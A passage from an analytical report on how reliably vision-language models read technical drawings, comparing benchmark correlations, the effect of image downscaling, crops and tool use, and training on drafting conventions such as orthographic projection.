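Larger studies of benchmark agreement mostly concern other kinds of images, but they show what correlations are typical. In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 1,000 questions about web pages, robots, games, first-person video and planning in 3D space, then compared the resulting ranking with rankings on several other tests. *OMIBench* (2026) does the same for olympiad problems that require several images. *BenchScope* (2026) covers text-only tests and has by far the most data, with scores for 4,576 models.

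| Tests compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BBH and MMLU-Pro, two text-only tests | 0.96 |
| AgentVQA's spatial questions and SpatialWorld, a test in simulated environments | 0.895 |
| AgentVQA and MMMU-Pro | 0.67 |
| OMIBench and OlympiadBench, which has single-image problems | 0.61 |
| AgentVQA and GPQA-Diamond, a science exam | 0.59 |
| OMIBench and MMIU, another test with several images | 0.54 |
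| AgentVQA and ChartQAPro | 0.44 |

The 0.895 result is encouraging for people who build domain benchmarks because it suggests that a set of multiple-choice questions can predict performance on a much more expensive test if both cover the same skill. However, it is based on only 12 models.

The 0.67 for MMMU-Pro is less impressive than it looks, because GPQA-Diamond, which has no images, does nearly as well. Most of the agreement may therefore come from general ability. A partial correlation, which removes what the science exam already predicts, makes this more precise. Suppose MMMU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond correlate at 0.7 with each other, which is an assumption and not a measurement. The partial correlation between AgentVQA and MMMU-Pro is then

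(0.67 − 0.59 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.59²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.45.

MMMU-Pro would still add something, but much less than 0.67 suggests.

Gupta and colleagues ran only 250 questions each from MMMU-Pro and ChartQAPro, and 150 from GPQA-Diamond. Chance differences in small samples reorder models with similar scores and lower the correlation, so the true correlations are probably somewhat higher. A model's settings can also greatly change its rank. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0% on AgentVQA with a high reasoning setting and 38.2% with reasoning off, which could put it near the top or near the bottom.

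General scores probably rank models least reliably among the strongest ones, where buyers most need the ranking. Zhang and colleagues used scores from over 100 models to compare how well the parts of one general benchmark, MMBench, agreed with each other. The parts agreed much better among the 50 weakest models than among the 50 strongest. Their explanation is that weak models tend to improve at everything together, while strong ones have different strengths. If this carries over to technical drawings, a general score can rule out bad models but is a poor guide for choosing among the best three.

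They also found that a random half of the questions in most benchmarks was enough to reproduce the models' ranking almost exactly. Predicting the scores to a similar standard took over 90% of the questions. Rankings are therefore easier to recover than scores even within one test, so it is unsurprising that the ranking held up better than the scores in the MMMU example.

The mix of questions in a test also affects how closely its scores correlate with those of other tests. Zhang and colleagues compared four tests of mathematics with images and found that MathVista correlated least with the others. About 30% to 40% of its questions were about general scenes, charts or scientific figures. When the researchers removed the general questions, its correlation with the other tests rose significantly. A general test might predict scores on drawings better if its makers reported scores on the diagram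 questions separately.

Even among ordinary documents, the best method depends on the material. *DISCO* (Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models with systems that first extract the text and then process it. On handwriting, text extraction got 9.9% of characters wrong, against 15.1% for the models. On single scanned pages from DocVQA, 88.0% of answers contained the correct text when a model was given the image directly, against 84.1% with text extraction. Text extraction did slightly better on multi-page documents.

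### The fall from ChartQA to ChartQAPro

Charts are the best-known case of a model scoring high on one test and much lower on a harder one. Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) reported in *ChartQAPro* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% on ChartQA but 55.81% on their new test. People scored 85.02% on it, so the questions weren't unreasonably hard.

ChartQA's charts come from four sources and are mostly bar, line and pie charts with the numbers printed on them, so a model can answer many questions by reading a label. ChartQAPro has 1,341 charts, including dashboards and infographics, from 157 sources. Some of its questions involve several charts, ask what would happen under an assumption, or have no answer.

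Part of the fall came from questions that required more reasoning, since Claude scored 43.58% when it answered directly and 55.81% when it reasoned step by step. But in a sample of 150 errors, Masry and colleagues found that the main problem for proprietary models was misreading values, often on crowded charts or where the value wasn't printed and the model had to estimate it from the height of a bar. This supports the view that printed labels had made the older test easy.

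Masry and colleagues also argue that ChartQA understated how far open models were behind. They compare Claude's 90.5% on ChartQA with 89.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, but the best open model they tested on ChartQAPro was the older Qwen2-VL-7B, at 37.17%. A later comparison gives that model 83.0 on ChartQA, so its gap to Claude grew from about 8 points on ChartQA to about 19 on ChartQAPro, though the order of the two didn't change. As with MMMU and the drawings, the easier test overstated the models' ability and made them look closer together.

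The 56% figure is now largely out of date. In the September 2026 comparison by Rasheed and colleagues, several leading models scored slightly above people on documents and charts. Those scores aren't from ChartQAPro, but the best models clearly read charts far better than they did in early 2025.

### The data that would settle the question

The most useful missing data are scores for the same 30 or so recent models on a general image test, a text-only exam and several tests of drawings. Every model would need the same reasoning setting, image resolution and tools on each test. Thirty models would be enough to distinguish a test that predicts drawing scores well from one that predicts them only moderately well, because an observed correlation of 0.9 would have a plausible range of about 0.8 to 0.95, and one of 0.6 a range of about 0.3 to 0.8.

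The drawing tests would also need more questions than DrawingVQA has, because shorter tests tend to be less reliable, which lowers their observed correlation with other tests. A test's reliability is the correlation between scores on two equally long versions of it. The observed correlation between two tests is roughly the true one multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. If a large exam has a reliability of 0.95 and a small drawing test 0.70, a true correlation of 0.85 would appear as about 0.69. Critics could then wrongly attribute the drop to a difference in the skills tested.

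*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which covers 12 tests related to robots and the physical world, offers a good template. It leaves out one model at a time, fits a regression to the other models, and predicts the missing model's score on each test from its scores on the other 11. Applied to drawings, the same method would show buyers how well a new model's published scores predict its score on plans. Running it with and without the text-only exam would show how much the image tests add. If a test of basic vision such as BabyVision predicted drawing scores better than MMMU-Pro did, that would support the critics who blame poor vision.

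None of this would measure the level. That requires the same engineers to take both the general test and the drawing test, under the same rules as the models. Jung and colleagues asked their 52 participants which of several tests best required reasoning about real engineering practice (40 chose DrawingVQA and 7 chose MMMU), but the participants' own scores on MMMU would have been more informative.

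## Whether a closer look removes the errors

Software often shrinks a large drawing before a model answers a question about it. A person reading a badly reduced photocopy would make mistakes too, even if they knew the drafting symbols. If shrinking caused most of the errors, better image handling would remove them, and the dispute over whether models don't know the symbols or can't perceive them clearly would matter much less.

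### What shrinking does to a sheet

Li and colleagues converted their architectural drawings to images at 200 pixels per inch. The median sheet was about 6,800 pixels long, or 34 inches, which matches a standard American sheet of 34 × 22 inches. The example here is therefore an image of 6,800 × 4,400 pixels.

Anthropic's *Vision* guide lists limits of 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 visual tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, with one token for each block of 28 × 28 pixels. With its long side at 2,576 pixels, the sheet would still need 92 × 60 = 5,520 tokens. Anthropic's code finds the largest size that meets both limits, here 2,380 × 1,540 pixels (85 × 55 = 4,675 tokens). Each side is 35% of its original length, and the image keeps about 12% of its pixels.

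Suppose the sheet is a floor plan at 1/8 inch to the foot. A 3-foot door is 75 pixels wide on the original and 26 after shrinking, slightly less than one block. A careful person could probably still recognise it. Windows lose more detail. A window in a six-inch wall might be drawn as three thin lines across 12.5 pixels, and shrinking leaves about 4 pixels for all three. On older Claude models, only 2.5 pixels remain and the lines merge into a gray band.

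OpenAI publishes similar rules, with blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. Applied to this sheet, the two companies' default settings give:

| Model | Size the model receives | Share of original length | Width of a 3-foot door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude before 4.7 | 1,372 × 888 | 20% | 15 pixels |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,978 × 1,280 | 29% | 22 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,380 × 1,540 | 35% | 26 pixels |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,956 × 2,560 | 58% | 44 pixels |
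| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 6,800 × 4,400 | 100% | 75 pixels |

The newest OpenAI models in the table receive the sheet at full size because it needs 29,394 blocks, just under the limit of 30,000. A 36-by-24-inch sheet at the same resolution would need 33,750, so OpenAI's software would reject it.

According to Google's *Media resolution* guide, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use about 1,120 tokens per image by default and 2,240 at most. If 1,120 tokens were spread evenly over this sheet, each would cover a square about 163 pixels on a side, which is large enough to fit four doors.

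Extra reasoning doesn't fully make up for lost detail. In *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, Pola reports that GPT-5.5 scored 65.2% on a version of MMMU-Pro at low image detail and 79.0% at the default, even though it reasoned 1.6 times as much at low detail.

It is less clear how much this matters for drawings. In DrawingVQA, cutting the sheets to a sixteenth of their pixels lowered the average score by only 5 points. But Li and colleagues found that accuracy on their architectural and transportation drawings generally rose with resolution, most clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

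### Eleven models on complete sheets

LED-BENCH, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, has 377 questions about 107 complete sheets: 174 questions on 45 mechanical drawings, 75 on 21 architectural drawings and 128 on 41 transportation drawings. Each model answered every question three times without tools. Three model judges marked each answer by majority vote under the all-or-nothing rule, without seeing the drawing. A human reviewer agreed with them on 86 of 90 sampled answers.

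These are the scores, in percent, rounded to one decimal place. The average gives the three fields equal weight.

| Model | Average | Mechanical | Architectural | Transportation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.7 | 58.8 | 48.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47.3 | 50.4 | 47.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8 | 46.4 | 48.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.5 | 57.5 | 35.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.9 | 41.0 | 17.8 | 39.8 |
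| Qwen3.7-Flash | 25.6 | 32.6 | 16.4 | 27.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.8 | 32.2 | 15.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 24.6 | 29.9 | 16.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.4 | 22.4 | 20.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4 | 32.0 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 13.3 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 15.4 |

The row for Gemini 3.5 Flash shows a trace of the shrinking effect. Gemini nearly ties with GPT-5.6 Sol on the mechanical drawings, which are small, with a median length of about 1,450 pixels. On the larger architectural and transportation sheets, it falls behind by 14 and 18 points respectively. One would expect this if Gemini represents every sheet with the same number of tokens while GPT-5.6 Sol keeps the full size. But the gap is larger on the transportation sheets even though they are only about half as long as the architectural ones, so image size can't fully explain it.

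GPT-5.6 Sol's score is better evidence that shrinking the images does not explain every error. Going by OpenAI's published defaults, the model received a typical architectural sheet without any loss of detail, yet it still got half of the architectural questions wrong. Some of those errors may come from the model's instability on very large images rather than from missing detail.

The results of the two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters count against the view that poor basic vision explains the failures. Qwen3.8-27B scored more than twice as high as Qwen3.6-27B on BabyVision but only 2 points higher on LED-BENCH, where it did better on architectural drawings but worse on mechanical ones. Basic visual skills, such as following a line through a tangle, are evidently not enough for reading a drawing.

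Every model did worse, though not dramatically worse, on the 166 questions that Li and colleagues labelled hard. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.57% on the medium questions and 48.47% on the hard ones.

All these scores could be somewhat higher with other settings. Li and colleagues left reasoning effort at each provider's default and told the models not to describe their reasoning, although models that can reason before answering were still able to. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on AgentVQA with high reasoning than with none, so its score of 52.65% on these drawings probably isn't the best it can do.

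### Where the answers go wrong

Li and colleagues sorted a sample of wrong answers into four stages. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Stage | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading local evidence | 12.1% | Reading 350 as 360 |
| Associating it with an object (binding) | 17.2% | Giving one beam's size as its neighbour's |
| Reconstructing relations | 47.3% | Connecting two roads that only cross |
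| Integrated reasoning | 23.4% | Finding every length but leaving one out of the total |

Few of the errors are simple misreadings, which fits Kondratenko and colleagues' argument well. The largest category covers errors about connections, direction, order, what a number applies to, where a measurement starts, and which parts of two views correspond. If these labels were right about the causes, larger images could fix little more than an eighth of the errors.

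### Crops and guided searches

Li and colleagues tested this directly with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. They compared the usual procedure, a single look at the whole sheet, with three ways of looking closer:

- Fixed crops: the model receives the whole sheet plus four overlapping pieces of it, all at once.
- Locate then reread: the model first picks at most two regions that seem relevant, then reads enlarged crops of them before answering.
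- Search then reread: the model first searches for several relevant regions, then rereads up to two of them and combines what it found.

| Method | Mean score of the four models | Change | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sheet only | 36.38% | | |
| Fixed crops | 49.34% | +12.96 | 20% |
| Locate then reread | 41.43% | +5.05 | 8% |
| Search then reread | 49.74% | +13.35 | 21% |

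The crops removed about a fifth of the errors, net of any new ones they caused, while only 12.1% of the errors in the sample counted as local misreading. If the shares from the sample apply to these four models, fixing every local misreading would have added only 7.7 points to the score, so at least 5 of the 13 points gained must have come from errors in the other categories.

The most likely explanation is that the stages describe where an error appears in the answer, which may not be where it began. Suppose a thin gap on a road plan separates a slip road from the main carriageway. If shrinking the image closes the gap, the model can read every road name correctly and still trace a route that doesn't exist. Someone classifying that error could reasonably call it a failure to reconstruct relations, even though a sharper image would fix it.

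Strict marking also magnifies small improvements. If every answer needed three independent readings, raising the accuracy of each reading from 71% to 79% would raise the share of fully correct answers from 36% to 49%, enough to account for the whole gain.

Crops probably do more than recover detail lost to shrinking. They raised scores even on the mechanical drawings, which OpenAI's models mostly receive without shrinking. A crop of such a drawing may contain no new pixels, but it has less clutter, and the model gets a second set of tokens for the same lines. The mean of four models can't separate these effects. GPT-5.6 Sol's individual gain would be useful to know, since that model had the least detail to recover.

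Locating a region first lowered the mean score on mechanical drawings from 44.12% to 36.47%, but raised the mean for the other two fields together from about 32.5% to 43.9%. This may be because a closer look restores detail but risks picking the wrong region. Small mechanical sheets have little detail to restore, and the wrong region is easy to pick on a mechanical drawing because the same hole appears in several views and its size may be in only one of them.

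An example with invented numbers shows how quickly wrong picks cancel the benefit of enlarging. Suppose a model answers 55% of questions correctly after enlarging the right region and 10% after enlarging a wrong one. It has to pick the right region 76% of the time to match the original 44%. At 59%, it would score about 36.5%, close to what Li and colleagues found. Search then reread also ends with at most two regions but did much better overall, so the mistake seems to be committing to a region too early.

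### Tools for looking closer

A model with tool access isn't limited to ready-made crops, because it can write code to crop, enlarge or measure an image and can look again repeatedly. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without tools on 161 questions about images that biologists use at work. In August 2026 the best models without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 26.5%. The table gives results with OpenCode, a program that lets a model run commands and inspect the output.

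| Model | Without tools | With tools | Increase in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5% | 45.8% | 37 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 35.2% | 285 times |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

Tools removed more than half of Claude Opus 5's errors, far more than crops removed in LED-BENCH. The surrounding program also matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1% when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-4.6V got worse with tools, so a model needs some skill to benefit from them.

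Lau and colleagues call the improvement a "perception gap". They argue that the models already had much of the scientific knowledge they needed but couldn't apply it through direct vision. They call the errors that remain with tools an "interpretation gap" and attribute them to misreading scientific conventions and misapplying other knowledge. The distinction is useful, but some of the improvement comes from code doing the work in place of vision, such as counting cells or finding the exact height of a band. Miscounting and similar errors made up 28% to 42% of each model's failures without tools, so code had many errors to fix. With tools, the models also did far more work per question, which alone may explain some of the gain.

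### The protein spot

By November the scores were higher. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reran the 161 tasks with tools and newer models, and gave credit only if all three attempts at a task were right. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%, or 103 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 101. In August no model without tools had scored above 17% on this stricter measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, about as many as GPT-6 Astra, but it solved only 45% all three times, so a user who got a correct answer from it once could easily get a wrong one on the next run.

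Inspecting images more with tools didn't reliably produce better answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Artificial Analysis also found that more intelligent models tended to call fewer tools. These results don't show that tools are useless, because a model that reads images accurately needs fewer checks.

One task shows the different ways of looking. It uses an image from gel electrophoresis, in which an electric field pulls proteins through a gel and separates them by mass. The model has to find the spot labelled 22 and use the scale beside the gel to estimate the protein's mass in kilodaltons (kDa). The correct range is 40–50 kDa.

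- GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it four times, looked again and answered correctly in six turns.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It measured the reference bands and calculated that the printed label was level with about 53 kDa, the tip of its arrow with 49.7 and the faint spot itself with 48.7. It also answered correctly.
- Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, with grids, guide lines and marked pixels. It answered 50–70 kDa.

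Grok found the right part of the gel, and its guide lines were accurate enough, but it apparently used them to measure the label and arrow instead of the spot. Further viewing didn't correct this binding error.

The image is only 412 × 409 pixels, so shrinking can't have hidden anything. Astra's enlargement added no information, but under OpenAI's rules it raised the number of blocks from 169 to 2,704, which gave the model many more tokens for the same faint spot. Enlarging can therefore help even when the original image is small enough not to need shrinking.

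### Agents in a set of construction documents

On a real project, the model may first have to find the right sheet. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, March 2026) tested AI agents on 196 tasks using sets of construction documents. The agents could run commands, extract text and turn pages into images. They ran on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced.

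Agents often failed because they hadn't found the right sheet or detail to interpret. When Mankodiya and colleagues added tools that index the documents' text and layout, the mean score for locating a drawing rose from 75% to 94%, and the score for technical questions about details rose from 46% to 79%. Three of the four authors work for Nomic, which makes the tools. Each agent tried each task only once, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

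Xu (2026), in *Index Light, Reason Deep*, more cleanly separates finding the right page from reading it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 1,323 questions about roughly 450 pages of bridge drawings. It got 93.0% right when given the correct page, 65.6% when a keyword search had to find the page first, and 24.3% when the search was based on descriptions of every page that the model had written in advance. Descriptions written before the questions are known will leave out most of the dimensions, so this method loses detail much as shrinking an image does. The 93.0% is probably too high, because the same model wrote the questions and the reference answers.

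GPT-6 Astra lost little accuracy when it had to search whole drawing sets in CivilCADBench, so finding the right sheet may already be less of an obstacle for the best models.

The tasks on callouts in AEC-Bench show a more persistent problem. Callouts are short notes that point at parts of a drawing. The researchers changed the text of some notes so that it no longer matched the parts they pointed at, and agents had to find the errors. In two of the 14 tasks, agents could find the error from the text alone, and they averaged about 100%. In ten others, they had to follow the line from the note and look at the part it pointed at. They averaged 5% on those, the equivalent of two successes in 40 attempts.

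Agents running in Codex turned pages into images in 96% of all runs, compared with 32% for those running in Claude Code, but the extra images didn't lead to better results on visual tasks. The indexing tools also made little difference to the callout tasks. The results table implies a rise from 25% to 29%, although the paper's text describes a fall.

### Errors that survive a closer look

A closer look clearly helps with small print, thin gaps, crowded details and anything that code can measure. If a model shrinks large sheets heavily, showing it the whole sheet once is a poor test of whether it can read drawings. Some of the low scores in this field partly reflect how the images were handled, and a firm that supplies crops or tools should expect higher scores.

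But roughly four fifths of the errors in LED-BENCH remained after the crops, and even the best model failed over a third of the VIALS-AA tasks on at least one of three attempts. The remaining errors are often about which elements belong together, as with Grok's label and the altered callouts. OpenAI warns that its models may struggle where lines differ only in style, such as solid, dashed and dotted. Enlarging a drawing makes the dashes easier to see, but the model still has to interpret them as a hidden edge, which is what they usually mark on a mechanical drawing.

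## Whether training on drawing conventions removes the errors

If models misread drawings because they never learned what dashed lines and similar marks mean, training on drawings should remove many of the errors. It should help much less if the errors come from how the models see, or from how they relate one view of an object to another. Kou and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on such training, using mechanical drawings. Some of their hardest questions depend on orthographic projection, the method behind nearly all such drawings.

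### One part in three views

Orthographic projection shows an object directly from the front, the top and one side, without perspective. *Blueprint2CAD* (Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that projections onto perpendicular planes represent a solid exactly, but only when the reader combines them. Each view omits one of the three dimensions. If x is width, y depth and z height, a point (x, y, z) appears at (x, z) in the front view, (x, y) in the top view and (y, z) in the side view.

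Take a steel block 60 mm wide, 40 mm deep and 30 mm high. A machinist cuts the right half down to a height of 10 mm, which leaves a step, and then drills a 10 mm hole straight down through the middle of the low half. The drawing would show:

- From the front, an L-shaped outline. The hole appears as two dashed vertical lines in the low part, because the metal in front hides it.
- From above, a rectangle with a line down the middle, where the step is, and a circle in the right half.
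- From the right, a rectangle with a solid horizontal line 10 mm from the bottom, where the step is. The hole is again a pair of dashed lines, below the solid one.

Suppose the question is how deep the hole is. The circle shows the hole's position and diameter but not its depth. The reader has to find the dashed lines at the same width in the front view and see that they run through the full 10 mm. If the part had two holes, one behind the other, their dashed lines would overlap in the front view, and only the side view could show which hole was deeper.

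Even the placement of the views is a convention. The view to the right of the front view usually shows the object from the right in American drawings, but from the left in Chinese and most European ones. In a view from the left, the tall half of the block hides the step, so the line for the step is dashed. A reader who assumes the wrong convention can misplace a feature even after seeing every line correctly.

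### What MechVQA asks

MechVQA has 3,281 drawings from textbooks, handbooks and design platforms, with 20,778 questions of ten types. Some require reading a printed value or a table entry. Others require working out a length from others, determining how the parts of an assembly fit together, or matching a three-dimensional picture to a set of views. For some of the questions about anomalies in a drawing, experts had removed a dimension or added a wrong one.

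Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.73% on text and tables, 58% on matching projected views and 46% on assembly relations. Kondratenko and colleagues would predict this pattern. The percentages imply only 44 test questions on text and tables and 50 on each of the other two types, so the exact scores are uncertain. But chance can't explain gaps of 40 and 52 points.

The preparation of the benchmark also suggests that models knew the conventions poorly. Kou and colleagues had strong models describe the drawings, and graduate students with mechanical training then corrected the descriptions. In an audited subset, the students changed only 1.0% of the labels for the kind of part, but 41.6% of the view counts and 37.8% of the entries for section views, which show a part as if it were cut open. The models often confused one kind of special view with another. The students also corrected 43.7% of the entries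 for technical requirements, such as heat treatment, so the models made reading errors too.

### A small model trained on drawings

Kou and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, to produce MechVL. They first used supervised training, which makes the model more likely to give the worked answer supplied for each drawing and question. Its total score rose from 60.23% to 76.36%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 77.28%.

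They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several answers to each question and training made the better ones more likely. Accuracy counted for 60% of an answer's reward, the quality of the explanation for 30% and the format for 10%. A first round on all the training questions brought the total to 81.95%. A second round, with more questions of the types the model was weak on, raised it to 84.85%.

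The table gives the scores in percent. The number of test questions of each type is worked out from the reported percentages.

| Type of question | Test questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and tables | 44 | 97.7 | 88.6 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Dimensions and annotations | 473 | 87.7 | 77.0 | 85.2 | 90.7 |
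| Identifying and counting | 43 | 76.7 | 62.8 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Locating items | 139 | 64.0 | 33.1 | 61.2 | 82.0 |
| Understanding structure | 48 | 52.1 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 83.3 |
| Geometric calculation | 246 | 73.6 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 76.8 |
| Assembly relations | 50 | 46.0 | 22.0 | 40.0 | 84.0 |
| Matching projected views | 50 | 58.0 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 |
| Finding anomalies | 245 | 78.4 | 62.9 | 84.5 | 86.9 |
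| Judging consistency | 75 | 82.7 | 49.3 | 69.3 | 78.7 |
| All questions | 1,413 | 77.3 | 60.2 | 76.4 | 84.9 |

Training removed about 62% of the small model's errors. Crops removed a fifth in LED-BENCH, though the models and questions were different. The gain on projected views, from 20% to 64%, is the best evidence that training can teach conventions. But MechVL still got over a third of those questions wrong and beat Gemini 3 Pro by only three questions. The total score hardly reflects this weakness, because a third of the test is about dimensions and annotations.

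Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger general model, scored 76.50% without any special training, about the same as the small model after supervised training. It was much better on assembly relations (62% against 40%). So at least part of what the small model learned from drawings also comes with greater model size, which is consistent with the more hopeful view.

The reinforcement learning results also suggest that missing knowledge wasn't the whole problem. For each question, the method compares an answer's reward Rᵢ with the rewards of the model's other answers:

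Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

A positive Aᵢ makes answer i more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose three of ten answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Aᵢ is then about +1.5 for each right answer and about −0.65 for each wrong one. If all ten are wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The version Kou and colleagues used discards such questions, along with those the model always gets right.

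So at any moment the model was learning only from questions it could already answer some of the time. Its score on assembly relations still rose from 40% to 84%. After supervised training, it probably knew enough to find many of the right answers but could not do so reliably.

### What the frozen encoder shows

During supervised training, Kou and colleagues changed only the language model. They left the visual encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model unchanged. An appendix mentions training "all model parameters", but this presumably means all of the language model's parameters.

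With a frozen encoder, the language model receives exactly the same visual tokens for a drawing before and after training. Write f(V) for the tokens that the encoder makes from image V. In the notation that Ahmed and colleagues used for the value of an image,

I(A; f(V) | Q) ≤ I(A; V | Q).

The tokens can't carry more information about the answer to a question than the image does, and a language model can't get more from the image than the tokens carry. Freezing the encoder fixes how much information the tokens carry. If the 16-point gain came from reading the drawings better, the tokens must already have contained the necessary details and the untrained model had failed to use them, so the encoder wasn't the weak point for those questions.

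This is a problem for the harshest critics, but MechVL's gain may not have come entirely from the drawings. A language model can learn which answers are typical for a given kind of question, and a text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on questions about X-rays beat radiologists this way. Kou and colleagues don't report a no-image baseline for MechVL, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from learning typical answers.

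The result also doesn't show that the encoder was good enough for the other questions. After supervised training, the model still got 24% wrong, and some of the details it needed may have been missing from the tokens. The later gain doesn't settle this, because Kou and colleagues don't say whether the encoder stayed frozen during reinforcement learning. *Structure-aware Contrastive Learning for Diagram Understanding of Multimodal Models* (2025) offers some evidence that encoders can be improved. It reports better results on several tasks after training CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on diagrams.

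### When the views don't match

Valverde and colleagues examined encoders more directly, using four frozen ones and a collection of 10,000 parts, each with line drawings and shaded pictures from the same six directions. Software compared the encoders' output to find a part's pictures from its drawings. The best encoder ranked the right part first 65% of the time when the software could match views by direction, and 43% of the time when it couldn't. Comparing only outlines gave 49% and 20%.

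The encoders evidently keep a lot of information about a part's shape, although much of it is about the outline. Information about which views correspond raised the best encoder's score by 22 points, far more than the difference between one encoder and another. This suggests that relating the views to each other is the harder problem.

Vision-language models had the same trouble. Valverde and colleagues gave them a front-view drawing and a shaded picture from one of the six directions, and asked whether both showed the same part. Six models scored between 52% and 67%, where guessing would score 50%. They included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which are fairly recent but not their makers' strongest models. When the two images did show the same part, Claude answered correctly 98% of the time for pictures from the right, but only 46% for pictures from above. Asking the models to reason step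 by step did not significantly improve their scores.

Training Qwen3-VL-8B on 20,000 pairs, which adjusted both its language model and its encoder, barely helped. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.5% on plain drawings, which could be chance, and from 66.0% to 69.9% on drawings with dimensions. The trained model mostly answered "no" more often. On plain drawings, it accepted 44% of the true matches, down from 61%. On a related task it wasn't trained on, choosing the right picture out of four, its accuracy fell from 31.7% to 24.1%, about the same as guessing.

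These results seem to contradict MechVL's success, but differences between the two experiments could explain why. Valverde and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.6% of the model, in what they call a quick attempt. Most of their non-matching training pairs had similar outlines, which probably made the model too inclined to reject matches. Their task may also be partly impossible, since a front view doesn't show a part's depth, and they give no human scores. Still, their plain drawings have no printed dimensions or notes. MechVL may owe some of its success to such text, in which case its training taught the model less about projection than it appears.

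### Questions from the same process

MechVL's training and test questions came from the same kinds of source, and the same models wrote them using the same templates. Kou and colleagues kept all the questions about a given drawing in either the training set or the test set, and grouped similar drawings to avoid near-duplicates. This should prevent the model from memorising the answers, but the model can still learn patterns in how the questions are written.

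For many questions, the reference answer was the majority answer from several strong models, and Kou and colleagues dropped questions without a clear majority. MechVL was therefore trained to match the majority answer and then scored on whether it did, even if most of the models had made the same mistake.

Another training study shows how misleading a test can be when its images are made the same way as the training images. In *TechING*, Nadeem, Shangari and colleagues (2026) trained the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to turn pictures of flowcharts and seven other kinds of diagram into code that redraws them. A program generated the roughly 115,000 training images. On new images from the same program, the trained model's average score was 4.5 times GPT-4o-mini's.

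They then tested the models on 545 diagrams hand-drawn on paper and whiteboards. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, found the boxes more accurately than the trained model on five of the eight kinds of diagram. On flowcharts, its F1 score for the connections between boxes was 0.88, against 0.63 for the trained model. The two tests aren't perfectly comparable, because the first scored the text of the code, which favoured a model that had learned to write it in the expected style. But a reader who saw only the first test would have picked the wrong model for most kinds of hand-drawn diagram.

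The training had some lasting benefits. Llama's score for connections in hand-drawn flowcharts rose from 0.21 to 0.63. For packet diagrams, which show how a network message divides into fields, the trained model found some of the fields (0.40), while every other model scored zero because it didn't recognise the type of diagram. Training probably helps most with conventions that a model has rarely encountered.

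Training on web images may carry over better. *From Terminology to Diagrams* (2026) collected 194,071 science diagrams from the web and reports that models trained on them match or beat leading general models on several diagram benchmarks. However, the diagrams illustrate middle-school science, where a model can often rely on general knowledge instead of reading the diagram closely.

MechVL's lead over general models is also probably out of date. Gemini 3 Pro and the other models in the comparison were released in 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra has since answered 92.5% of the cross-view questions in CivilCADBench correctly. Mechanical sheets may be harder, since the best model that Li and colleagues tested on them in October 2026 scored 58.81%. However, nobody has published MechVQA scores for the newest models.

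### Drawings from another source

Researchers have to test a trained model on drawings from another source to find out whether it learned conventions or only patterns specific to one benchmark. Kou and colleagues didn't do this with MechVL. *K-OPSD* (Bai, Chionna and colleagues, 2026) reports a very small test of this kind, using models trained on AECV-Bench, the benchmark with the floor plans.

Supervised training used 100 examples, and a second stage, in which the model learned from its own work, used 150. In the second stage, the model answered each question eight times, and a program kept only answers whose result and reasoning both passed a check. If all eight failed, the model tried again with the right answer as a hint. The program then removed the hint and kept the new reasoning only if it passed the same check.

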